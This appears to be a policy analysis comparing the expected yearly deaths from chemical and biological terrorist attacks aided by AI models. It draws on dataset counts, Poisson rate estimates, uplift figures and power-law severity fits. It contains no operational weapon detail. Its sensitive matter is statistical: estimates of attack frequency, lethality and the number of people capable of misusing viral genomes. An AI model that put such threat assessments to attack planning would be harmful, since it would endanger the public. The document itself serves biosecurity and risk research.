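# Comparing the expected harm of chemical and biological attacks aided by AI

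## The question and the terms it uses

A chemical attack harms people with a poisonous substance, while a biological attack harms them with a disease or with a poison that comes from a living thing. Chemical attacks are easier to carry out and more common, but a biological attack that used a contagious disease could start an epidemic and kill millions. Large AI models could help people carry out either kind by explaining science that an attacker would otherwise need years of training to learn. Anyone who wants to guard against such help needs a way to compare the harm from each kind of attack in order to decide how much effort each deserves.

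AI developers have generally put biological risk first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, prioritizes biological threats that could cause a pandemic over chemical weapons. Some security experts, including Hersman and Nelson in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), want to give more weight to attacks that are more likely. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how often attacks happen and how much a model helps, and partly about which harms to count. Considering only the worst possible events gives chemical attacks little weight, but a total of all expected deaths has to include them.

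### Chemical, biological and transmissible

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, defines them by purpose. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty, and its guide *What is a Chemical Weapon?* defines the term as a chemical used to intentionally cause death or harm through its toxic properties. The treaty lists particular chemicals, but a toxic chemical doesn't have to be listed to count as a weapon. It counts as one unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. For example, chlorine at a waterworks is legal, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone intends to hurt people with it.

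This definition covers the release of a nerve agent in a city and, read literally, the poisoning of one person by a relative. A count of everything it covers will include many events with few deaths in each, while a count of only attacks on crowds will include fewer events with more deaths in each. An analyst can use either count, as long as the number of attacks and the deaths per attack come from the same one. Multiplying the wider count by the deaths in a typical attack on a crowd would give a total that is far too high.

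*Biological weapons*, a page from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes these weapons as spreading "disease-causing organisms or toxins" to harm or kill humans, animals or plants. The organisms include bacteria, viruses and fungi. Purpose matters here too, because Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, reproduced in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, forbids states to hold biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty also covers weapons against crops and livestock, which a comparison of human deaths leaves out.

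Toxins, the poisons that living organisms make, fall under both treaties. Ricin, which comes from the castor bean, is the usual example. OPCW notes that ricin is on one of the chemical treaty's lists, and UNODA includes it among the agents that past biological weapons programmes tried to produce. The same ricin attack can therefore appear in lists of both chemical and biological attacks, so anyone who combines the lists has to check for duplicates.

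Whether an agent passes from person to person matters more for an estimate of harm than its legal class. Toxins cannot reproduce, so they affect only the people they reach directly (Tuzmukhamedov 2021, citing an arms-control lexicon). Some living agents also rarely spread between people. Anthrax is a grave disease, but patients hardly ever infect others, so the harm from an anthrax attack depends on how many people the release itself exposes.

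A transmissible agent, such as the virus that causes smallpox or influenza, is different because each patient can infect others after the attack is over. If every case led to two more, one infection would produce 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of transmission. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for special concern about biology, one of which is that the effects of an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target. Such spread is not certain, because an outbreak dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

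Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, makes the same distinction by defining an epidemic as more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a transmissible pathogen. COVID-19 and the 2009 swine flu meet this definition, but the 2001 anthrax letters do not. The law therefore groups anthrax with smallpox, even though its harm adds up in the same way as a chemical weapon's. An estimate that pooled all biological attacks would mix those that harm only the people exposed with those whose toll can keep growing.

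### Frequency, severity and expected harm

Frequency is the expected number of attacks of a given kind per year. For very rare attacks, it nearly equals the probability of at least one attack in a year. For example, a frequency of 0.01 per year means a chance of just under 1% in any given year. Severity is the harm one attack causes, measured in deaths unless stated otherwise.

Deaths are the easiest unit to compare, but they are only part of the harm. The OPCW notes that blister agents such as sulfur mustard cause many casualties but kill only a small share of them, and survivors may have lasting damage to their eyes or lungs. Counting only deaths understates the harm of such an attack, and of an epidemic that leaves survivors disabled or shuts down an economy.

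Expected harm combines frequency and severity. For attacks that all kill the same number of people, it is one multiplied by the other. Real attacks differ in size, so the calculation sorts them by size, multiplies within each size and adds up the results:

*H* = Σ *fᵢ* × *dᵢ*

Here *fᵢ* is the yearly frequency of attacks of size *i*, *dᵢ* is the number of deaths in one such attack, and *H* is the long-run average number of deaths per year. Take an imaginary kind of attack that comes in three sizes:

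| Deaths in one attack | Attacks per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 (one in 50 years) | 20 |
| All sizes | 11.02 | 60 |

Fewer than one attack in 500 is of the largest size, but attacks of that size account for a third of the expected deaths. Rare, very large outcomes like these make up the tail of the distribution. Someone who kept records for ten years would have about an 82% chance of seeing no attack of the largest size, and would then estimate the expected harm at roughly 40 deaths a year instead of the true 60.

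The table is similar to a list proposed in a classic paper on risk, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). The analyst lists everything that could happen, with the likelihood and damage of each item, then orders the list by damage and adds up the likelihoods, starting from the worst item. This produces a curve that gives the chance of at least each level of damage. When applied to yearly frequencies and deaths, it is called an exceedance curve. In the example, the curve shows 11.02 attacks a year that kill at least 2 people, 1.02 that kill at least 20 and 0.02 that kill at least 1,000. The area under the curve is the expected harm, 60 deaths a year, but the curve cannot be recovered from that figure alone.

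Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish frequency from probability, terms that people often use interchangeably. They define a frequency as a measurable result of repeated trials, and a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about an event that has never happened. Chemical attacks have happened often enough for people to count them. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, as Righetti notes, so any yearly figure for one is a probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, which an analyst must estimate from indirect evidence. They argue that probability is the only tool available where data are lacking. But a figure based on judgment can look as reliable as one based on counts when both appear in the same column.

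### Two risks with the same expected harm

Suppose that chemical attackers strike a hundred times a year and kill 100 people each time. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that starts an epidemic and kills a million. Both cases are invented, with numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and neither is an estimate of anything real. The expected harm is the same:

- chemical attacks: 100 × 100 = 10,000 deaths a year
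- epidemic: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths a year

People would experience the two threats very differently. The chemical attacks would kill about 100,000 people every decade, and they would happen regularly enough for police and hospitals to become familiar with them. The epidemic has a 1% chance of happening in any year, so the chance of getting through a decade without it is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.90. In roughly nine decades out of ten, the biological death toll would therefore be zero, and in the tenth it would be a million or more.

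This makes the historical record a poor guide to how likely the epidemic is. At a yearly chance of 1%, fifty years without one would still be more likely than not (0.99 to the fiftieth power is about 0.61), so such a record would be little evidence that 1% is too high. It would be strong evidence against a much higher figure, such as 10%, which would make fifty years without an epidemic only about 0.5% likely. A record without disasters can rule out high probabilities but not low ones, and low ones still matter when the disaster would kill a million people.

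Kaplan and Garrick would object to calling these two risks equal. They write that defining risk as probability times consequence equates a rare, very damaging event with a frequent, mildly damaging one, and that the two are "clearly not the same thing at all." For them the whole curve is the risk, and its average leaves out too much. The objection is sound to a point, since a country would prepare quite differently for the two cases. But the average still correctly measures how many people each risk kills in the long run, which is ten thousand a year. Someone who wants to rank the epidemic higher has to say what makes it worse besides the number of deaths.

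### Baseline and uplift

Some attackers will succeed without using AI. The baseline is what the frequency or expected harm of attacks would be without AI. Uplift is the increase over the baseline due to AI, whether in an attacker's chance of success or in the harm done.

Uplift depends on what the attacker would have done without AI, as Anthropic notes in discussing how much of an attack's damage could fairly be attributed to AI. If a poisoner gets help from a chatbot but would have killed the same number of people without it, the uplift in deaths is zero. If a would-be bomber switches to chemicals on a model's advice and kills 30 people where the bomb would have killed 20, the uplift is 10 deaths. Uplift can be negative when bad advice leads an attacker to abandon a method that works for one that fails.

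The expected harm added by AI is *H* calculated with AI minus *H* calculated without it. AI could raise the number of attacks, or it could make attacks deadlier without making them more common. The sum over attack sizes in *H* covers both effects, because a deadlier attack is counted at a larger size.

Righetti works through the case of attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people and estimates a 0.15% yearly chance, at baseline, that such attackers cause an epidemic. That chance would rise to 1.0% if AI systems passed certain levels of skill at helping with laboratory work and planning, and if nobody added safeguards. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an uplift of 12,000. These estimates are very uncertain, with overlapping 90% ranges of 146 to 35,000 deaths a year at baseline and 1,200 to 305,000 with AI.

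The same result can be stated as a multiple: AI would make the expected harm seven times as large. The difference is the safer figure for comparing two kinds of attack, because a small percentage rise can mean many more deaths when attacks are already common. Increasing a baseline of 2,000 deaths to seven times its size adds 12,000 deaths, and so does a 10% rise on a baseline of 120,000.

AI companies also use "uplift" in a narrower sense, to mean how much better people do on a test task with a model than with the internet alone. A higher score on a written plan is evidence about an attacker's chance of success. To estimate deaths, an analyst also has to estimate how many people would try an attack, how many of them would fail even with a model's help, and how much harm the rest would do.

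### "Nearer" and "level"

Counting all expected harm might bring chemical risk closer to biological risk, or it might make the two equal. Equality is a much stronger claim, and evidence that the two risks are closer is not enough to establish it.

Tail-focused accounting ranks risks by their largest events. If only events that kill at least 10,000 people count, the epidemic in the invented pair keeps its 10,000 expected deaths a year, while the chemical attacks, which kill 100 people each, drop to zero. Under expected-harm accounting, every death counts, so the chemical attacks also total 10,000 deaths a year. The two totals are equal only because the numbers were chosen to make them so. If each chemical attack killed 10 people instead of 100, switching to expected-harm accounting would still narrow the gap, but the chemical total would be 1,000 deaths a year, a tenth of the biological figure.

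"Nearer" is a weak claim, because removing a size limit that excludes every chemical attack must bring chemical risk closer to biological risk, since any number of deaths is more than none. Whether the two risks are "level" depends on the actual figures. Because the estimates for epidemics are so uncertain, "level" can only mean that the two totals are within a factor of a few of each other.

Which risk is larger can also differ between the baseline and the uplift. Suppose the invented pair describes a world without AI, where each risk causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, and AI then brings five more chemical attacks a year and raises the yearly chance of the epidemic from 1% to 2%. The extra chemical attacks add 500 expected deaths a year and the extra chance of an epidemic adds 10,000, so the harm that AI adds is twenty times larger on the biological side. With different numbers, AI could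 add more harm on the chemical side.

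## Estimating how often chemical and biological attacks occur

Chemical attacks outnumber biological attacks in every large public dataset, by about eleven to one under one way of counting and by between three and four to one under another. Most of the difference comes from decisions about what to count, which an analyst has to make before treating any count as a frequency.

### What counts as an attack

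The broadest counts include plots, so they record a person who only planned to poison a crowd as well as one who released a chemical and killed people. Narrower counts require an attempt to use an agent, and the narrowest include only attacks that caused harm. An analyst who starts from plots also has to estimate what share of them end in an attack, and that share differs between chemical and biological plots.

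The main datasets leave out attacks by governments, so they would not count a government attack with bombs filled with the nerve agent sarin. Syria arrested a former officer in July 2026 on suspicion of overseeing the production of such bombs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Syria arrests former officer on suspicion of overseeing sarin bomb production* (2026). Leaving out government attacks suits a comparison of what AI adds, since governments can hire chemists and biologists, but it removes some of the deadliest chemical attacks on record.

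Attacks by insurgents are harder to classify. Counts of non-state attacks usually include those in which an armed group fires chlorine at soldiers, even though these have more in common with warfare than with a poisoning in a peaceful city.

Terrorism datasets also require a political, religious or other ideological motive, so they exclude most poisonings of a single victim and some prominent attacks. Binder (2025) notes in *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* that four of the five toxin attacks on the US president since 2012 were purely criminal. The University of Maryland's terrorism database therefore omits them.

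Some counts of chemical and biological attacks include tear gas, pepper spray and acid, which rarely cause mass deaths. Others include hoaxes and threats. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites a tally of 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 and 24 biological crimes from 1990 to 2015, or about one of each a year. It warns that many such events were hoaxes, threats or attacks without casualties.

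Toxins, which both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention cover, can be counted as either chemical or biological weapons. In October 2026, a federal grand jury in Ohio indicted a man under biological-weapons law for possessing ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). How toxins are classified affects estimates of how often each type of attack occurs, because they make up about half of the biological entries in some datasets.

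### The Global Terrorism Database

The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) covers more than 200,000 incidents from 1970 to 2020, according to START, the University of Maryland research centre that maintains it. To be included, an incident must meet at least two of three criteria: a political, economic, religious or social goal, an intent to coerce or intimidate, and a setting outside legitimate warfare (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025, *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*). Righetti points out that plots that police foil or attackers abandon may never enter the database.

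The cleanest comparison counts both kinds of attack by the same rule. Tin, Granholm and colleagues (2021), in *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, searched the Global Terrorism Database (GTD) for 1970 to 2018 and excluded ambiguous cases. They found 347 chemical attacks (7.1 a year) and 31 biological attacks (0.63 a year), a ratio of about eleven to one.

Two later papers extended the search to 2019. *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) counted 33 biological attacks, 21 of them in the United States. *Chemical Agent Use in Terrorist Events* (Tin and Ciottone, 2022) counted 292 attacks with a chemical as the primary weapon, so the ratio of chemical to biological attacks falls to about nine to one. Acid was the most common agent listed, with 52 attacks. Tear gas was used in 27, and pepper spray or mace in 9. Excluding these three groups leaves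 204 chemical attacks and a ratio of about six to one.

Researchers who use the same database still get different counts of attacks. For chemical attacks, DeLuca, Chai and colleagues (2020), in *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks*, counted 383 up to 2017, while Castro-Delgado and colleagues removed duplicates and counted 353 up to 2021. The longer period cannot contain fewer attacks, so the two teams must have selected or cleaned their data differently. For biological attacks, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* gives 38 events for the years in which Tin and colleagues (2022) found 33. Including plots changes the counts by much more than these differences of 10 or 15%.

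### POICN and its successor

START also built a database of non-state incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*. It covers ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts to use an agent, plots and "proto-plots". *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019), which introduced the database, reported 517 events from 1990 to 2017.

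Its successor, the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database, had 593 events by mid-2024. Binder reports that 76.9% of them (about 456) involved a chemical agent and 22.3% (about 132) a biological one. Some events are counted in both categories because the plotters considered both kinds of agent. The ratio of chemical to biological events is 3.5 to one, much lower than in the GTD.

Of the 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. About 237 of these involved a chemical agent and 28 a biological one, which brings the ratio back up to 8.5 to one. Roughly half of the recorded chemical events were attacks or attempts, compared with about a fifth of the biological events. The true shares are probably lower for both, because abandoned plots are less likely than attacks to reach the public record.

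An earlier version of the database gave nearly the same results. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*, counted 434 chemical and 123 biological events from 1990 to 2020. They explain that the database gives toxins their own label and then marks each as primarily biological or primarily chemical. It also records the agent the plotters intended to use, even if they ended up with another. Ricin alone accounted for 51 of the 123 biological events.

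In the current version, toxins feature in 51% of biological events. Counting those events as chemical would leave about 65 biological events and raise the ratio of chemical to biological events from 3.5 to between seven and eight to one. Leaving out insurgencies would lower the ratio. Binder finds that at least 122 of the 284 attacks happened when and where an insurgency was active, and finds very little sign of serious biological work by insurgents. If all 122 were chemical, excluding them would leave about 115 chemical attacks, or four for each biological one.

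The university has also started a smaller database of crimes without an ideological motive, mostly from 2014 to 2023. It contains 48 attacks or attempts, 39 chemical and 9 biological, and all the biological ones involved toxins. Although the database is incomplete and relies heavily on US court records, it averages nearly five attacks or attempts a year. The terrorism database has recorded no more than ten events, including plots, in any year since 2017. Such crimes may therefore have been about as common as terrorist attacks in recent years, and leaving them out could halve the estimated frequency.

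| Counting rule | Period | Chemical (per year) | Biological (per year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTD, one search for both kinds | 1970–2018 | 347 (7.1) | 31 (0.63) | 11 |
| GTD, chemical as primary weapon | 1970–2019 | 292 (5.8) | 33 (0.66) | 8.8 |
| The same, without acid, tear gas, pepper spray and mace | 1970–2019 | 204 (4.1) | 33 (0.66) | 6.2 |
| CBRN Event Database, attacks and attempts | 1990–mid-2024 | 237 (6.9) | 28 (0.81) | 8.5 |
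| The same, outside insurgencies | 1990–mid-2024 | about 115 (3.3) | 28 (0.81) | 4 |
| CBRN Event Database, with plots | 1990–mid-2024 | 456 (13) | 132 (3.8) | 3.5 |
| The same, toxins counted as chemical | 1990–mid-2024 | 456–523 (13–15) | about 65 (1.9) | 7–8 |
| Criminal attacks and attempts | mostly 2014–2023 | 39 | 9 | 4.3 |

The count of attacks and attempts is the most useful for comparing expected deaths, because it doesn't require guessing how many plots go ahead. By this count, there are about seven chemical attacks a year and somewhat less than one biological attack. The biological rate covers poisonings and anthrax letters, so the likelihood of an epidemic requires a separate estimate.

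### From counts to rates

Dividing a count by the number of years gives a rate, but a small count could easily have come out higher or lower by chance. The standard way to allow for this is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the true rate is λ attacks a year, the probability of exactly *k* attacks in *T* years is:

*P*(*k*) = e^(−λ*T*) × (λ*T*)^*k* / *k*!

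A 95% interval covers the rates that fit the observed count, *k*, reasonably well. If the true rate were at the lower end, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing *k* or more attacks, and if it were at the upper end, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing *k* or fewer. For 33 biological attacks in 50 years, the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.93 a year. For larger counts, *k* ± 1.96√*k* is close enough. For 292 chemical attacks, it gives about 259 to 325, or 5.2 to 6.5 a year. The ratio of the chemical rate to the biological rate is less certain than either figure suggests, and chance alone would allow anything from about 6 to 13.

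These intervals are too narrow, because attacks cluster in campaigns. DeLuca and colleagues found an average of 6 chemical attacks a year up to 2011 and 24.9 a year from 2011 to 2017, when the wars in Syria and Iraq drove up the number. The 32 incidents that Castro-Delgado and colleagues found in 2016 would be almost impossible at a steady rate of seven a year. Binder traces the main peaks to Aum Shinrikyo in Japan in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. A single group in China accounts for 22 events in 1998.

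The biological record is even more dominated by a few attackers. Anthrax was the known or suspected agent in 20 of the 31 attacks that Tin and colleagues (2021) found, and investigators suspect that one person carried out most of the American anthrax attacks. Counting all 20 as a single campaign would slightly undercount the campaigns, but it would leave 12 in 49 years, or about one every four years. The number of people who decide to attack with a biological agent is therefore well below the number of attacks.

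### When the count is zero

No non-state attacker has caused an epidemic, so the estimated rate would be zero, but the Poisson formula still gives an upper limit. If such epidemics occur at an average rate of λ per year, the probability of none in *n* years is e^(−λ*n*), which equals 5% when λ*n* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n* per year, because at any higher rate the chance of no epidemics in *n* years would be less than 5%.

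Fifty years without an epidemic attack by a non-state group rule out only rates above about 6% a year. Righetti's baseline estimate of 0.15% is forty times lower, and lowering the bound to that level would take 2,000 years without such an attack. The calculation also assumes that the rate stayed constant and that investigators would have recognised a deliberate epidemic.

Counting from just after an attack makes the upper bound on the attack rate too low, because the gap without attacks will tend to be longer than one counted from a randomly chosen date. Binder notes that every biological attack or attempt in the database since 2011 used a toxin. Twelve and a half years without an attack using a living agent would give an upper bound of 0.24 such attacks a year, which is too low because that period begins just after the last one.

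Any estimate below the bound has to rest on comparisons with other events. Righetti looked for people who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they had been able to make one, and found about two comparable cases in thirty years. This implies a rate of roughly 0.01 attempts a year per million people with a science or engineering degree. A comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents gave a rate about ten times higher. Righetti combined such rates with the number of people able to make and use a virus, and estimated the chance of an attack at about 1% a year, with a 90% range of 0.1% to 8%. Most such attacks would fail to start an epidemic.

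These figures could be too low if public records miss cases. Righetti found only about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts believed that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, public records miss more than 95% of these people. The share of attacks missed may be smaller, because an attack that kills people is much harder to overlook than a plan.

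### Why biological attacks are rare

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience and reports that biological attacks are rare because biological weapons are hard to make and work poorly as weapons. An attacker cannot control when a virus spreads or whom it reaches, and vaccinating one's own side in advance would reveal the plan. For almost any goal, a bomb, a gun or a chemical is cheaper and more predictable.

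Experts disagree about how much the difficulty of an attack limits the number of possible attackers. Of the experts Olvera consulted, one estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 people in American universities have the skills and access to misuse the genome of a virus, while another estimated 40 to 70. The patience required limits the number further. Righetti estimates that only about 8% of people willing to spend a month on such a project would keep at it for a year.

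An epidemic also fits poorly with most terrorists' aims. Many care more about drawing attention to a cause than about killing as many people as possible, and a contagious disease could kill their own supporters. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists toward non-transmissible weapons such as chemicals and anthrax. But these reasons matter less to a doomsday cult or to someone acting alone, who has fewer allies to protect.

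Chemical attacks are also rare, even though many of them needed little skill. *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* found 292 among 156,772 terrorist incidents, or 0.19%. If difficulty were the only obstacle, attackers would use easily available chemicals far more often. Of the 32 CBRN plots that Binder lists as abandoned, at least 12 led to a later plot with conventional weapons. A preference for simpler weapons must therefore explain a good part of the rarity.

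Biological attacks are probably rarer than chemical ones more because they are difficult than because few people want to carry them out. Recent biological attacks used toxins rather than living agents, which fits this explanation, although toxins also suit an attacker who wants to choose the victims. The relative importance of difficulty and motivation matters for forecasting, because a drop in difficulty would lead to many more attacks if many people already wanted to carry them out.

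### Whether past rates still hold

Forecasters have already misjudged the trend in chemical attacks once. In 2020, DeLuca and colleagues described chemical terrorism as increasingly common, based on data that ended in 2017. With four more years of data, Castro-Delgado and colleagues found that incidents had fallen from their 2016 peak to between three and five a year by 2020 and 2021. The pandemic may have contributed, but the decline started well before it. Nearly half of the incidents in the Middle East and North Africa since 1970 occurred in 2016 and 2017, so the end of one campaign can explain much of the fall.

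Neither dataset reaches 2025, and news reports can only partly fill the gap. In September 2026, Canadian police arrested a 24-year-old from Quebec City who allegedly planned a chemical attack for Islamic State (Saint-Arnaud, *Quebec City man accused of planning a chemical attack to benefit ISIS*, 2026). The same month, India's National Investigation Agency charged a doctor and two other men over an alleged plot, linked to Islamic State, to poison people with ricin (IBTimes UK, *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror' Plot To Carry Out Mass Poisoning*, 2026). The FBI arrested a Pennsylvania man accused of planning to poison food at synagogues, who had discussed using ricin or cyanide (The Yeshiva World, *TERROR PLOT FOILED*, 2026).

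All three cases are alleged plots, so none would add to a count of attacks. If plots were included, the Quebec case would count as chemical, the Indian case as biological, and the Pennsylvania case possibly as both. The Ohio ricin case would belong in a terrorism dataset only if the motive was ideological.

Three cases in a month do not show that the rate has risen. The Indian charges concern an investigation that was already under way, so only two of the cases are new arrests. The CBRN Event Database has recorded at most ten events in any year since 2017, and at ten a year, about one month in five would have two or more. A month that stands out for its arrests is also unrepresentative of the year.

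A reasonable estimate for a year without a large chemical campaign is three to seven chemical terrorist attacks and fewer than one biological attack, which would most likely use a toxin. War can quickly change the number of chemical attacks. Binder reports that every attack in the database from 2021 to mid-2024 took place in Ukraine or Russia. If another armed group took up chemicals as Islamic State did, there could again be thirty attacks in a year.

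## Estimating how many people one attack harms

Estimating deaths from the number of attacks requires an estimate of how severe attacks are, and a single average is a poor one. In one dataset of chemical and biological terrorism, the 1995 release of the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway accounts for 96% of everyone killed or injured. This makes the average far higher than the toll of a typical attack, but leaving Tokyo out would ignore nearly all the harm. A distribution, which gives the probability of each level of harm, represents both typical attacks and rare, much more harmful ones.

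### Chemical attacks

A chemical cannot multiply, so the amount released and the number of people it reaches limit the harm. The death toll is the number of people exposed times the share of them who die.

Most chemical attacks kill nobody. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found that the most common number of deaths per attack in the Global Terrorism Database was zero for every class of chemical. The deadliest attack killed 200 people, and the highest number of injuries in a single attack was 5,500.

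A few large attacks raise the average number of casualties above the median. Tin and colleagues counted 965 deaths and 7,540 injuries in the 434 chemical events of the CBRN Event Database, or 2.2 deaths and 17 injuries per event. The median number of deaths must be zero, since nearly half of these events were only plots and many attempts also fail to kill.

Including plots also lowers the mean. All the deaths come from the roughly half of events that were attacks or attempts, which average about 4 deaths and 33 injuries each. Multiplying seven attacks a year by 2.2 deaths, the mean for all events, would give only half the true total.

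One attack can greatly change the average number of casualties. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) examined 19 chemical or biological attacks that injured or killed at least one person. The mean was 274 casualties, but it falls to 11 without the Tokyo attack. The data list 5,012 casualties for Tokyo, a figure they warn is too high. Even so, according to *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020*, chemical attacks caused the three highest casualty totals of any terrorist attacks in the region during that period, although attacks with explosives were eighteen times as common.

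The 1984 industrial disaster in Bhopal, India, gives an upper reference point. Toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant and spread through the city. The state government attributed 3,787 deaths to the leak, and some later estimates exceed 15,000. No chemical terrorist attack has killed close to either number. If one chemical attack in 1,000 killed 3,787 people, the mean would rise by about 4 deaths per attack, nearly doubling. At seven attacks a year, such an attack would happen about once in 140 years, so its absence from a fifty-year record is weak evidence for leaving it out of the estimate.

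### Two distributions for biological attacks

Non-transmissible agents such as toxins and anthrax need a severity distribution like the one for chemicals. Tin and colleagues found 19 deaths and 59 injuries in 123 biological events. About a fifth of such events were attacks or attempts, so the mean is roughly 0.7 deaths per attack. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes an anthrax release, allegedly linked to biological warfare, that killed at least 66.

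An attack with a transmissible agent may cause an outbreak that dies out after a few cases, or it may start an epidemic. Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War had both outcomes. The average was 330 casualties per attack, but one attack led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. These attacks show how much the two outcomes can differ, but they are weak evidence about what a small group could do because a state with an army carried them out.

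The mean severity of such an attack is

mean = (1 − *p*) × *L* + *p* × *E*

where *p* is the probability that the attack starts an epidemic, *L* is the average number of deaths if it does not, and *E* is the average if it does. Suppose that one attack in 100 starts an epidemic that kills a million people, and that the others kill 5 each. The mean is then about 10,005 deaths, a toll that neither outcome comes near. Almost all of it comes from *p* and *E*, so better data on small attacks would hardly improve the estimate. For *E*, Righetti uses 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

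### The power law

Researchers often describe the sizes of terrorist attacks and epidemics with a power law. If *X* is the number of deaths in one event and *x*₀ is the smallest size that the law covers, then for any *x* above *x*₀:

*P*(*X* > *x*) = (*x*₀/*x*)^*a*

The exponent *a* controls how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. Raising the size threshold tenfold makes events above it about 25 times rarer when *a* is 1.4, but only five times rarer when *a* is 0.7.

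The mean is the area under this curve. Up to *x*₀ the probability is 1, so that part contributes *x*₀. The rest contributes the integral of (*x*₀/*x*)^*a* from *x*₀ to infinity, which equals *x*₀/(*a* − 1) when *a* is above 1. Adding the two parts gives

mean = *a* × *x*₀/(*a* − 1)

When *a* is 1 or less, the integral is infinite and the distribution has no finite mean. Dividing events into bands, each covering sizes ten times as large as the last, shows why. When *a* is 1.4, each band has 1/25 as many events as the one before, but those events are ten times as deadly, so the band adds about 40% as many expected deaths and the total is finite. When *a* is 0.7, each band adds twice as many expected deaths as the one before, so the total grows without limit.

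Contagion can produce such a distribution. Taleb (2020) notes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that deaths in a pandemic can have an undefined mean even though extreme growth rates are rare. Suppose an outbreak grows from *x*₀ deaths to *x*₀e^*G*, and the probability that *G* exceeds any value *g* is e^(−*ag*). Substituting ln(*x*/*x*₀) for *g* gives the power law above. Each equal increase in *G* multiplies the death toll by the same factor, so moderate differences in growth lead to large differences in deaths. A chemical release has no comparable growth process.

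### Why a short record usually gives too low a mean

Take an imaginary kind of attack that always kills at least 10 people and follows a power law with *a* at 1.4. The true mean is 1.4 × 10/0.4, or 35 deaths. To build a typical record of ten attacks, divide the distribution into ten equally likely parts and take the middle size from each:

10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 18, 21, 27, 39, 85

These ten attacks kill 252 people, an average of 25. For the average to reach 35, the largest attack would have to kill 183 people instead of 85. Each attack has a 1.7% chance of killing more than 183 people, so the chance that at least one of ten does is about 16%. The average from a record of ten attacks is therefore usually too low.

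A few records give an average that is far too high. If the largest attack killed 1,000 people, the average would be 117. Over many records, the errors cancel and the averages centre on 35, but an analyst has only one record. When *a* is below 1, there is no true mean, and the average tends to keep rising as the record gets longer.

### What the terrorism data show

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, fitted a power law to the attacks that killed at least 10 people in a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. Their exponent of 2.4 is for the probability of an exact death toll. The exponent for the probability of exceeding a given toll, *a*, is 1 lower, at 1.4. Because *a* is greater than 1, the mean for attacks in this range is finite.

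A simplified calculation can test whether the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, with 2,749 deaths in the database, was too large to fit the pattern of other attacks. The database has 994 attacks that killed at least 10 people. Under that pattern, each had a probability of (10/2,749)^1.4, or about 0.00038, of killing at least 2,749. The expected number of attacks that large is therefore 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%. The attack was unusual but consistent with the pattern.

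Other curves fit the data about as well but give different estimates. To measure the uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard left out the New York attack and refitted each curve to thousands of random resamples of the remaining attacks. The power law gave a 30 to 35% chance of an attack that large over the forty years. A stretched exponential, which falls faster at high death tolls, gave 19%, and a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, gave 11%. The exponent also depends on the database. In the Global Terrorism Database, the best fit was *a* = 1.9 for attacks with at least 39 deaths, though the power law matched those data less well.

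These fits mostly describe bombings and shootings. For chemical and biological attacks alone, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 2.3% chance of an attack as deadly as the one on New York over the same period, with a 90% range from 0 to 8.5%. For explosives, the estimate was 37%. Chemical and biological attacks had the heavier tail, but they were so rare at every size that a very deadly attack was still more likely to involve explosives.

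The evidence for that heavier tail is weak. Clauset and colleagues found *a* = 0.5 for the 19 chemical and biological attacks, which would mean no finite average. But their fit combines injuries and deaths, and the overstated Tokyo figure dominates it. The fit also puts the median at only 4 casualties.

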